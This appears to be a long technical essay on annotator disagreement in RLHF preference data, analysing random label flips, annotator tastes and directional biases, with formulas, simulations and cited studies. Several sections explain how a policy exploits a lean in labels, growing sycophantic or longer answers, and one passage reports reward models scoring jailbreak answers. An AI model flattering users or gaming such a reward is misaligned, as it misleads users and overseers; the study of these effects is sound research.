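Discarding the pairs on which two annotators disagree reduces the share of wrong labels from 16.1% to 3.5% in the dataset with random errors, but only from 37.2% to 32.5% in the one with shared errors. In the dataset where annotators follow their tastes in length, the share stays at 50%.

Collecting more labels per pair would identify the coin flips. Ten randomly chosen annotators would be unanimous on 46% of pairs in that dataset, compared with 17% in both the random-error and length-taste datasets. In each of those two, about 84% of annotators choose the same response in each pair, and the votes alone do not show whether it is the better response or the longer one.

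The tastes do become visible when the same people label many pairs of responses, because any two annotators in the length dataset agree either always or never. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, recommends calculating agreement for each subgroup of annotators for this reason. In one of his examples, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.708 for all five annotators but ranges from 0.593 to 0.801 for pairs of annotators. This check would miss the same overall preference for length if each annotator picked the longer response on a random 83.9% of response pairs. Any two annotators would then agree about 73% of the time, and a policy would gain just as much from writing longer responses.

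### Low agreement without exploitable error, and the reverse

Low agreement is not evidence of an error that a policy can exploit, as the random-error dataset shows, and high agreement is not evidence against one. Annotators in the unanimous dataset agree on everything, yet a policy could exploit the 20% of labels that are wrong as easily as in the shared-error dataset, provided that the misleading pairs have a feature in common. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* reports a similar point that Kahneman and his co-authors make about judges: inconsistency implies that someone has made an error, but consistency does not imply that nobody has.

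Another judge helps only if it does not share the bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, acknowledges that a model will agree with people if it repeats their errors. This limits every test that uses human labels as the reference. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with language models, therefore keeps two explanations of agreement open as judgments come in: the label may be correct, or the judges may share a bias.

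Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also conclude that high overall agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for finding reliable labels. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8. At 95% confidence, up to 125 of those agreements, or 13.8%, could be coin flips that happened to match. If five annotators have a kappa of only about 0.64 but are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, at most 5% of the unanimous labels are coin flips. Their model does not account for shared errors, so it would classify every item in the unanimous dataset as easy and every label as trustworthy.

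Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated how each kind of error affects a learner. They trained a neural network to predict one of five labels from a single feature, using labels they had corrupted in two ways. When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than it appeared, because some of its correct predictions counted as mistakes against faulty test labels. When the simulated annotators overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its measured accuracy was then too high when kappa was low, and could be too high even with kappa above 0.8 if the feature was only weakly related to the true label.

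Artstein objects that these errors were synthetic, so the experiment shows only that, in theory, reliable labels and successful learning need not go together. The objection is fair as a limit on what the simulation shows about real annotation, and it applies equally to the five datasets above. But a possible counterexample is enough to block an inference from the agreement rate alone. How often real annotators' errors lean in one direction is a separate, empirical question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports directional inconsistency in two RLHF datasets.

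The annotators' accuracy would not show how much their errors distort the results either. The unanimous dataset has fewer wrong labels than the coin-flip dataset (20% against 27%), but its errors all point the same way whenever the misleading pairs share a feature. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives an example from a simulated drug trial in which annotators record adverse events. Random errors pulled the estimated effect of the treatment towards zero, to 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but each missed events in only one group of patients. The estimate was 0.37 when the missed events were in the treatment group and 1.43 when they were in the control group, and both were further from the truth than 0.62.

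### An annotator who is strict with every response

Some annotators are consistently harsher than others, which looks like a bias because the difference is always in the same direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists scoring higher than other annotators as an example of systematic error, and harshness is the same error in the opposite direction.

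An annotator's strictness cancels out in a preference label because it lowers both responses' scores equally, just as generosity raises both equally. Strictness therefore causes neither random nor taste-based disagreement about which response is better, and a policy cannot exploit it.

Differences in strictness between annotators can lower an agreement statistic calculated on scores. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), an analysis of benchmarks for emotional text, three annotators gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. For one pair of annotators, the correlation between scores, which ignores differences in strictness, was 0.166, while Krippendorff's alpha, which counts them as disagreement, was −0.109. But even that correlation is very low, and the three annotators also disagreed about which systems wrote better text. They therefore differed in more than strictness, and comparing responses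 directly would not have brought them close to agreement.

Researchers who study noise use the term "level noise" for differences in strictness between annotators. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. In preference data, an annotator's average label is how often that person picks the response shown first. An annotator may consistently favor the first response, but if the software shuffles the order, the policy can't control which position its response gets. The habit then adds random error because it is unrelated to anything in the responses.

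Strictness does affect comparisons when it applies to only one of the two responses. An annotator who is harsh about factual slips but forgiving about omissions will favour short, cautious answers, and this preference is a taste. Strictness can also affect only one response when a project compares scores from different people. If a strict annotator scores response A and a lenient one scores response B, B has an unfair advantage. Assigning annotators at random makes this advantage a random error. If the strict annotators score most of the long responses, perhaps because they are the most experienced, it becomes a directional bias against length, even though none of them has a preference about length.

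## Random disagreement: why it gives a policy no direction to follow

A policy learns from differences in reward. If long responses score higher than equally good short ones, training makes the policy write longer responses. Random errors create no such difference, because they favour the shorter of two equally good responses as often as the longer.

This argument has three premises: annotators' errors are independent of the responses' features, annotators err on fewer than half of comparisons, and there are enough labels for the errors to average out. If all three hold, the reward model should rank responses in the order error-free labels would have given.

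### From a flip rate to a ranking

Suppose an annotator who made no errors would choose response A over response B with probability p, and that chance errors reverse a share f of labels, called the flip rate. The annotator can end up choosing A by preferring A and not flipping, or by preferring B and flipping. The observed probability is therefore

p′ = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model to study training on faulty labels. Subtracting ½ from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½). When f is less than ½, the factor 1 − 2f is positive, so p′ stays on the same side of ½ as p.

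If random label flips were the only source of disagreement, a flip rate of 0.161 would produce 73% agreement. At that rate, a response that should win 88% of the time wins 76%, and one that should win 30% wins 36%. A response that should win half the time still does, so padding an answer without improving it doesn't raise its win rate.

The pairwise result covers two responses, but a reward model has to rank many. Let W be a response's average chance of beating a fixed set of opponents. Averaging the formula over those opponents gives W′ = f + (1 − 2f)W. Win rates of 70% and 60% drop to about 64% and 57%, so the two responses stay in the same order. If every response is compared with every other equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by their number of wins, so with enough labels it recovers the true order.

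The fixed set of opponents matters because flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose response A is 4 points better than a weak response, and annotators compare it only with that one. At a flip rate of 0.161, the fitted gap is 1.56. Response B is only 3.5 points better than the weak response, but annotators compare B with a middling response 1.5 points below it, and compare the middling response with the weak one, which is 2 points lower still. The fitted gaps are 0.92 and 1.14, which put B 2.06 points above the weak response and ahead of A. More labels on the same pairs would not correct this.

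Real datasets are closer to this example than to a full tournament. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that a response typically appears in a single comparison, so the reward model has to infer its score from its text. A policy could exploit the distortion only if some feature of the responses correlated with having close rivals. Chowdhury and colleagues also offer a correction for when the flip rate is known. They subtract a share of the opposite label's loss from each label's loss, which cancels the effect of the flips on average.

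The flip rate need not be constant. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more often when two responses are close in quality but are still right at least half the time. Under that assumption, a better response is still more likely to be preferred over any given alternative, so ranking responses by win rate keeps them in the same order.

### What random errors cost

Random flips move every comparison towards 50–50 but leave the scatter in the labels about the same, so detecting a preference takes more labels. If A should win 60% of the time, it is 10 points above an even split, and a flip rate of 0.161 reduces that lead to 6.8 points. Detecting the smaller lead with equal confidence takes (10/6.8)², or about 2.2, times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the flip rate. A flip rate of 0.245, which corresponds to 63% agreement,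 requires 3.8 times as many labels as no flips.

When independent flips are the only source of disagreement, (1 − 2f)² equals 2a − 1, where f is the flip rate and a is the agreement rate. This is also the value of kappa when the labels are evenly split. At 80% agreement, a developer therefore needs about 1.7 times as many labels as with error-free annotators, and at 60% agreement, five times as many. Developers can use the agreement rate to estimate how much data to buy, provided the errors are random.

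Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of policies and a known flip rate f, the error of their corrected method is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2f), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. As f rises toward 1/2, n must grow as 1/(1 − 2f)² to keep the bound constant.

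Random errors also shrink the reward gaps that the policy trains on. At a flip rate of 0.161, a Bradley-Terry gap of 2 becomes about 1.14. Small gaps shrink by about a third, and no shrunken gap can exceed 1.65, because even a perfect response loses 16.1% of its comparisons.

Smaller reward gaps between responses give the KL penalty more relative weight. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the starting odds of one response over another by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4, while a gap of 0.068 multiplies them by 3.9. The policy still moves in the same direction, but less far, and developers can make up most of the difference by lowering β. If they instead generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), the size of the gaps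 makes no difference.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observed this shrinkage in real datasets. They randomly flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained four reward models, differing in size or version, on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and 14 of the 16 kept at least 88%. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probabilities clustered around 50% rather than shifting to favor the wrong response.

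### Errors that a learner ignores and errors that it copies

Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation so they could compare a learner's output with the true labels, which is impossible when every available label comes from a fallible person. They generated 3,000 items, each with a five-valued feature and one of five true labels. Each label made up between 17% and 25% of the items. They tested eight strengths of relationship between the feature and the label, and corrupted the labels to different degrees to produce kappas from 0 to 1.

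Reidsma and Carletta trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels, then scored its predictions for the other 1,000 items against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

When errors were random, the network's true accuracy exceeded its measured accuracy, and the gap was larger when the feature was a stronger predictor. Even at very low kappas, the network did not learn the errors because they contained no pattern. Random errors also lower the measured accuracy of reward models. With a flip rate of 0.161, a reward model that picks the better response 90% of the time will match only 77% of held-out labels. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of labels from annotators who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all of those annotators' errors were random, the reward models picked the better response about 83% of the time.

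When the simulated annotators overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and some of its mistakes counted as correct because they matched the corrupted test labels. With the strongest relationship between feature and label, this inflated measured accuracy once kappa fell below about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, it happened at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers in the field usually tolerate. With the weakest, it could happen even above 0.8, the conventional threshold for reliable data. The pattern was the same for larger and smaller datasets.

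Reidsma and Carletta consider overuse of a label a realistic error. In transcripts of conversations, one person may habitually mark "Yeah" as agreement and another may mark it as a sign of listening. The equivalent in preference data is a habit of choosing the longer or more confident response.

### Dropping unreliable annotators

Stiennon and colleagues got no improvement from leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement. A rough calculation shows how inaccurate those annotators would have to be for dropping them to help, assuming their extra errors were random. Each added label contributes signal in proportion to 1 − 2f, where f is the annotator's error rate, while the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of labels. If training weights all labels equally, a few extra labels help as long as their value of 1 − 2f is more than half that of the rest. When most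 annotators are right on 84% of pairs, labels from anyone who is right on more than about 67% are worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues had already dismissed their weakest annotators, so few of those remaining may have been less accurate than that.

Another of their results is more direct evidence on whether the errors were random. On comparisons with enough labels, taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent, researchers erred as often as annotators, and all comparisons were equally hard, agreement would have risen to about 78%. If everyone had been right on the easy pairs and guessing on the rest, it would have stayed at 72%. But a preference for longer summaries shared by researchers and annotators could produce the same rise as random errors, so the result doesn't rule out directional bias.

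Removing individual wrong labels is harder than removing annotators. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on what one label per comparison can reveal. If half of all labels are flipped and the true reward gap is 2, even a method that knew the gap would be wrong 12% of the time about whether a label was flipped, because annotators sometimes prefer the lower-scoring response. Partial correction still helps. Ordinary DPO got steadily worse as Luo and colleagues flipped more labels, but the win rate of their method, which discounts or reverses labels that the model strongly contradicts, did not fall with 10% to 30% flipped.

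### Corrupted grades and 300,000 noisy labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, corrupted the labels of HelpSteer2, which grade each comparison from −3 to 3, and trained reward models to predict the grades. In one set of runs they replaced some of the labels with random grades, and in another they moved labels by one level. They tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether a reward model gives the better response a higher score.

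When a comparison had a winner, replacing its label with a random grade reverses the preference three times in seven on average. The second column of the table gives the expected share of these comparisons that are reversed.

| Training labels | Preferences reversed | RewardBench average | RewardBench, ordinary chat | RewardBench, hard chat | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.3% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 65.4% |
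| 25% replaced at random | 11% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| 50% replaced at random | 21% | 75.7% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| 75% replaced at random | 32% | 72.2% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| All replaced at random | 43% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 45.2% |
| All moved one level | 0% | 84.6% | 95.5% | 69.3% | 64.7% |

With three quarters of the labels replaced, the reward model still ranked 87% of ordinary chat pairs correctly, but it was close to guessing on the hard ones. That fits the calculation of how many labels are needed, since small differences in quality take the most labels to detect. Differences of a few points between rows may be due to chance. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the labels by one level, the RewardBench average varied between 80.8% and 84.6% without falling steadily.

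The paper's term for the one-level shift, "systematic noise", makes the result sound more reassuring than it is, because each label was equally likely to move up or down. A shift could turn a slight preference into a tie, or the reverse, but it could never reverse which response was preferred. The experiment therefore shows that reward models tolerate errors about the strength of a preference, but it does not test annotators who favour one kind of response.

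In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger experiment on how noise affects the value of additional data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as their standard of quality and had it judge 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. For the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. Two simulated annotators with that error rate would agree on between 55% and 66% of comparisons, around or below the bottom of the published range for human annotators.

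Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The highest quality they reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For reward models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, this curve explained about 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels follow the curve less closely because more labels are needed for the errors to average out.

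Because growth is this slow, losing effective labels to noise matters less in a large dataset. If errors divide each label's value by 2.2, 300,000 labels are worth about as much as 136,000 without those errors. On the fitted curve, that loses about 11% of the improvement from increasing the dataset from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

These labels were favourable to the argument, though, because their errors were random by design and fell mostly on close pairs, where picking the wrong response does little harm. Even under similar conditions, errors do damage when the amount of data is fixed. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels with error rates from 5% to 38%, and the models selected worse responses as the error rate rose.

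### The premise that annotators are most likely to break

It is reasonable to assume that annotators are right on more than half of comparisons overall. The assumption that there is enough data holds only to a degree, because label flips in a finite dataset can form chance patterns that leave fixed errors in the reward model. The least safe assumption is that errors are independent of the features of the responses, since length, tone and technical detail affect what annotators notice and how easily they can check it.

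Error rates vary from item to item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes disagreement as typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. This variation is fairly harmless if it depends only on the prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Higher error rates shrink the reward gaps on difficult prompts but don't change the order of the responses.

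Random labelling errors can change how responses rank if they are more common for some responses than for others. Suppose that, without errors, response A would win 80% of its comparisons with a fixed set of opponents and response B would win 75%. A is densely technical, so annotators mislabel a random 10% of its comparisons but none of B's. A's win rate falls to 74%, below B's, although the likelier winner of each comparison does not change. A policy trained on these labels would learn to avoid technical detail even where it improves the answer.

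Errors that directly favour a feature, such as a habit of choosing the longer response, violate the premise more seriously. If only one of two equally good responses has the favoured feature, the labels no longer split evenly between them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that standard training does not remove such an error.

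## Disagreement that follows annotators' tastes

If one annotator wants a short answer and another wants a long one, neither is mistaken, and collecting more labels won't resolve their disagreement. The argument about random errors doesn't apply here, because it depends on dissenting labels being mistakes that enough other labels will outvote. Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement in preference data comes from such differences in taste, and that treating it as noise produces models that serve only one group of users.

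### Why annotators split

Zhang and colleagues read samples of "diverging pairs", comparisons on which annotators had opposing preferences, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Such pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
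| Errors that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
| Which reading of a vague prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model should attempt the task at all | 4% | 4% |

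The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than annotators' errors, influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

That conclusion is plausible, but the method can't fully establish it. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, without asking annotators for their reasons or checking whether someone who chose the 53-word answer also chose short answers elsewhere. Annotators who are guessing can also disagree about two responses that differ in length. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58. The share of diverging pairs doesn't establish the conclusion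 either, since random errors alone could divide four annotators on about half of all pairs.

### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained one set of reward models on the majority vote for each pair of responses and another on every individual label. On new pairs, they recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

On MultiPref, the models trained on majority votes gave the majority's choice an average probability of 0.80 on diverging pairs and 0.79 on pairs where nobody opposed that choice. On HelpSteer2, the averages were 0.72 and 0.75. The averages are close partly because majority voting turns a 3–1 split and a 4–0 split into the same training label. But training on every label barely helped the models distinguish the two kinds of pair. The averages fell to 0.66 and 0.67 on MultiPref, and to 0.68 and 0.72 on HelpSteer2.

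The problem with these models is that they are about equally confident whether or not annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model's scores ranked a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models trained on every label scored 44% on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2. The models may not be overconfident about the divided pairs, because a 3–1 split counts as diverging, and 0.66 is less than the 75% of annotators who chose the winner in such a split.

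A reward model that predicted a spread of scores for each response, rather than a single number, reached 62% and 58% without becoming less accurate at predicting labels. The text of the responses therefore partly indicates which pairs people will disagree on. If disagreement came only from errors unrelated to the text, the model could not have predicted it, but errors that cluster on difficult pairs could produce the same result.

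### Annotators who disagree with themselves

An annotator with stable tastes should give similar items similar scores. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called an annotator inconsistent on a pair of similar items if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

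Both figures probably overstate the instability. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs that the researchers examined further, only 65 involved the same response twice, and different responses can deserve different scores. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of similar prompts differed in how harmful they were, so some difference in scores was appropriate. The other three pairs had the same meaning in different words, yet 16.7% of their paired ratings were more than 30 points apart, which is still a lot. It is also hard to explain by taste why one PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

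Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points, but the results in their appendix support smaller effects. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority verdict. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. The 13 points is the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

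The more consistent half gave higher harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency has a direction. Some of the relationship may come from their consistency measure, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt near 100 counts as consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild from severe prompts may not. The annotators also rated single prompts, whereas preference labels compare two responses, so an annotator's general strictness cancels out. Permissiveness would affect preference labels only if it changed which response the annotator chose, for example by leading them to favour an answer over a refusal.

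Some differences between people also appear to be stable. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict 50 of a person's harm ratings after seeing the other 100. Its average error was 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Part of that improvement may again reflect how strictly each person rates. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), adjusting a shared reward model to each user improved the win rate of responses on PRISM by around 10% over a single reward for everyone. Personal tastes are therefore consistent enough for a model to learn, even though the same people often contradict themselves.

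### When tastes leave a policy something to exploit

When annotators are evenly split between preferring long and short responses, a policy gains nothing by changing the length of its answers. But if annotators choose by length alone and 60% prefer long responses, two annotators agree on only 52% of pairs, yet the Bradley-Terry formula gives long responses an advantage of 0.41 points, and training can amplify even a small advantage.

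Tastes have to balance within each kind of prompt, because a policy can adapt to the prompt. If annotators prefer long answers about history and short ones about code, their average length preference may be zero, but the policy can still learn a length preference for each subject. Tastes also have to balance across the labels rather than across the public. Only 189 people annotated MultiPref, and those who labeled the most had the most influence.

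A policy that can't tell users apart satisfies more of them by always giving the response the majority prefers than by varying its responses in proportion to their tastes. If 60% of users prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, always writing long answers satisfies 60% of users, whereas writing them 60% of the time satisfies 52%. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives this advantage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the likely result as "preference collapse", in which stronger optimization concentrates on a few favoured responses and the majority's view becomes more dominant than it was in the data.

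With more than two options, a reward model may give its highest score to a response that isn't the majority's favourite. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators' tastes differ, a reward model trained on unlimited labels for randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by win rate, the share of comparisons each one wins. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short answers to medium ones and medium to long, while 40% prefer medium to long and long to short. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the medium one 70% and the long one 20%. A policy trained on this reward model learns to write medium answers, although most annotators prefer short ones.

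Replacing annotators with a language model can turn divided opinion into a preference for one side. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A policy trained on those choices would learn to comply more often, even if the people had been evenly split.

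### Whether the majority's taste is an error

If most annotators like long answers, the policy may learn to write them. Whether the reward is then wrong depends on what "quality" means. If it means whatever most annotators choose, there is no error. If it means what each user would choose, the policy fails everyone who wants a short answer. If it means correctness, and longer answers are no more correct, then rewarding length is an error even if every annotator and every user likes long answers.

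The majority's choice is a poor standard when the minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 20, mentioning it helps by 3.2 units on average. It still loses 80% of comparisons, because preference labels record which response users preferred, not by how much.

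Pluralists also object to pooling because a question can have several good answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They had 20 Malaysians judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people, and a method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others.

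That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each acceptance had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-backed response. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were applying different standards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that with three annotators per item, a 2–1 split could come from a difference in values or from one person misreading the post. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to publish each annotator's labels, which would at least let researchers check whether the same people repeatedly dissent in the same way.

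Pooling also has a reasonable defence. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, but many differences over style may come close. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences can give more influence to people with extreme views. A developer who releases one model has to give it some default behaviour. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises averaging for erasing conflicting preferences but accepts that a single model can be only so pluralistic.

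Following the majority seems acceptable as a default for matters such as length and format, since a user who wants a shorter answer can ask for one. It is harder to defend when the labels mix standards that ought to stay separate. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, annotators chose the more helpful reply in one part and the less harmful reply in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, but one trained on both parts did so for 25.1%.

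The harmlessness-only model's accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance, so dropping the other labels did not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. When they ranked responses by the low end of that range rather than the average, the harmful answer ranked higher on 13.4% of jailbreaks, down from 32.1%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

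## Directional bias: how a lean in the labels changes a policy

When annotators lean towards one kind of response, more labels make the reward model's estimate of that lean more precise rather than averaging it away, and the policy then trains on that estimate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the effect on sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. Their results about training hold for any measurable feature of a response, including length.

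### How training reweights responses

The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives response y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(βr(x,y)) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward, and Z(x), the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimization. It is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient in Stiennon and colleagues' formula, so their coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to a β of 20.

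Let g be 1 for a response that has some feature and 0 for one that lacks it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the share of responses with the feature by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance over the starting policy's responses. The feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight e^(βr), which means that responses with the feature have a higher average weight than responses without it. If p is the starting share, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights with and without the feature, the change equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

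Under weak optimization, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the feature's frequency changes by roughly βp(1 − p) times the difference in mean reward between responses with and without the feature. The feature therefore becomes more common if responses with it have a higher average reward.

The stronger the optimization, the more its result depends on the highest scores. Suppose every answer correcting the user scores 0. Of the answers agreeing with the user, 98% score −0.1 and 2% score 0.5, so they average about −0.09. If 30% of answers agree at the start, training with β = 1 lowers that share to 28%, as the averages would suggest. Training with β = 10 raises it to 59%, because the answers scoring 0.5 grow from 0.6% of the policy's output to 52%.

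### A 55% preference for flattery

Suppose annotators compare a flattering answer with an equally good plain one and choose the flattering one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 7.4. If 30% of the starting policy's answers are flattering, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.19, and flattering answers reach 76% of the output. With β = 20, they reach 96%. If annotators chose the flattering answer 50% of the time, the gap would be zero and their share would stay at 30%.

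Real answers also differ in quality, but this need not weaken the effect. If quality scores vary in the same way among flattering and plain answers, training favours better answers equally within each group, and the odds of a flattering answer over a plain one still rise by a factor of 7.4.

Two annotators agree on only 50.5% of these pairs (0.55² + 0.45²), close to the 50% expected from coin flips. Distinguishing those two agreement rates would take about 40,000 pairs with two labels each. Counting how often annotators chose the flattering answer would distinguish 55% from 50% with about 400 labels. If such pairs made up a tenth of a dataset, removing the lean would lower the overall agreement rate by 0.05 percentage points.

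Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for best-of-N sampling, in which a response's weight depends on its rank rather than on the size of its reward. If the answers' scores differ only because of flattery, the best of four will be flattering unless all four are plain. Flattering answers then make up 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the selected answers, whether annotators choose flattery 55% of the time or 51%. Differences in quality do weaken the effect here, because a very good plain answer can outscore a flattering one.

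### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

To connect labels with rewards more generally, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the probability that annotators choose the agreeing response to log-odds, then average the log-odds over pairs drawn from the starting policy. If the Bradley-Terry model fits annotators' choices exactly and labels are unlimited, this average has the same sign as the gap in mean reward. In the flattery example, both equal 0.20.

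The average log-odds and the overall win rate can lean in opposite directions when one kind of response loses very heavily on a few pairs. Suppose the agreeing response beats the correcting one 60% of the time on nine tenths of pairs, but only 2% of the time on the rest, where the correction is outstanding. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.02, so weak optimization would make them slightly less frequent.

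Real choices never fit the formula exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also bound the error a poor fit can cause. An average log-odds of 0.20 still guarantees a positive reward gap if all actual and fitted choice probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the fitted ones are off by less than 3.2 percentage points on average.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may lean towards agreement because it feels more supportive, even to someone who doesn't share the user's belief. Annotators may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the lean should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses.

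### When a policy can exploit a lean

A lean has to be consistent enough to survive averaging over annotators, but individual annotators can still vary. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the reward model as fitting the average of people's choices across their changing states. If annotators chose flattery 60% of the time during the stressful half of their shifts and 50% during the rest, the average would be 55%, as in the example. The lean can also be limited to one kind of prompt, as a taste for length can.

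The policy must be able to produce the feature, which rules out a response's position on the annotator's screen.

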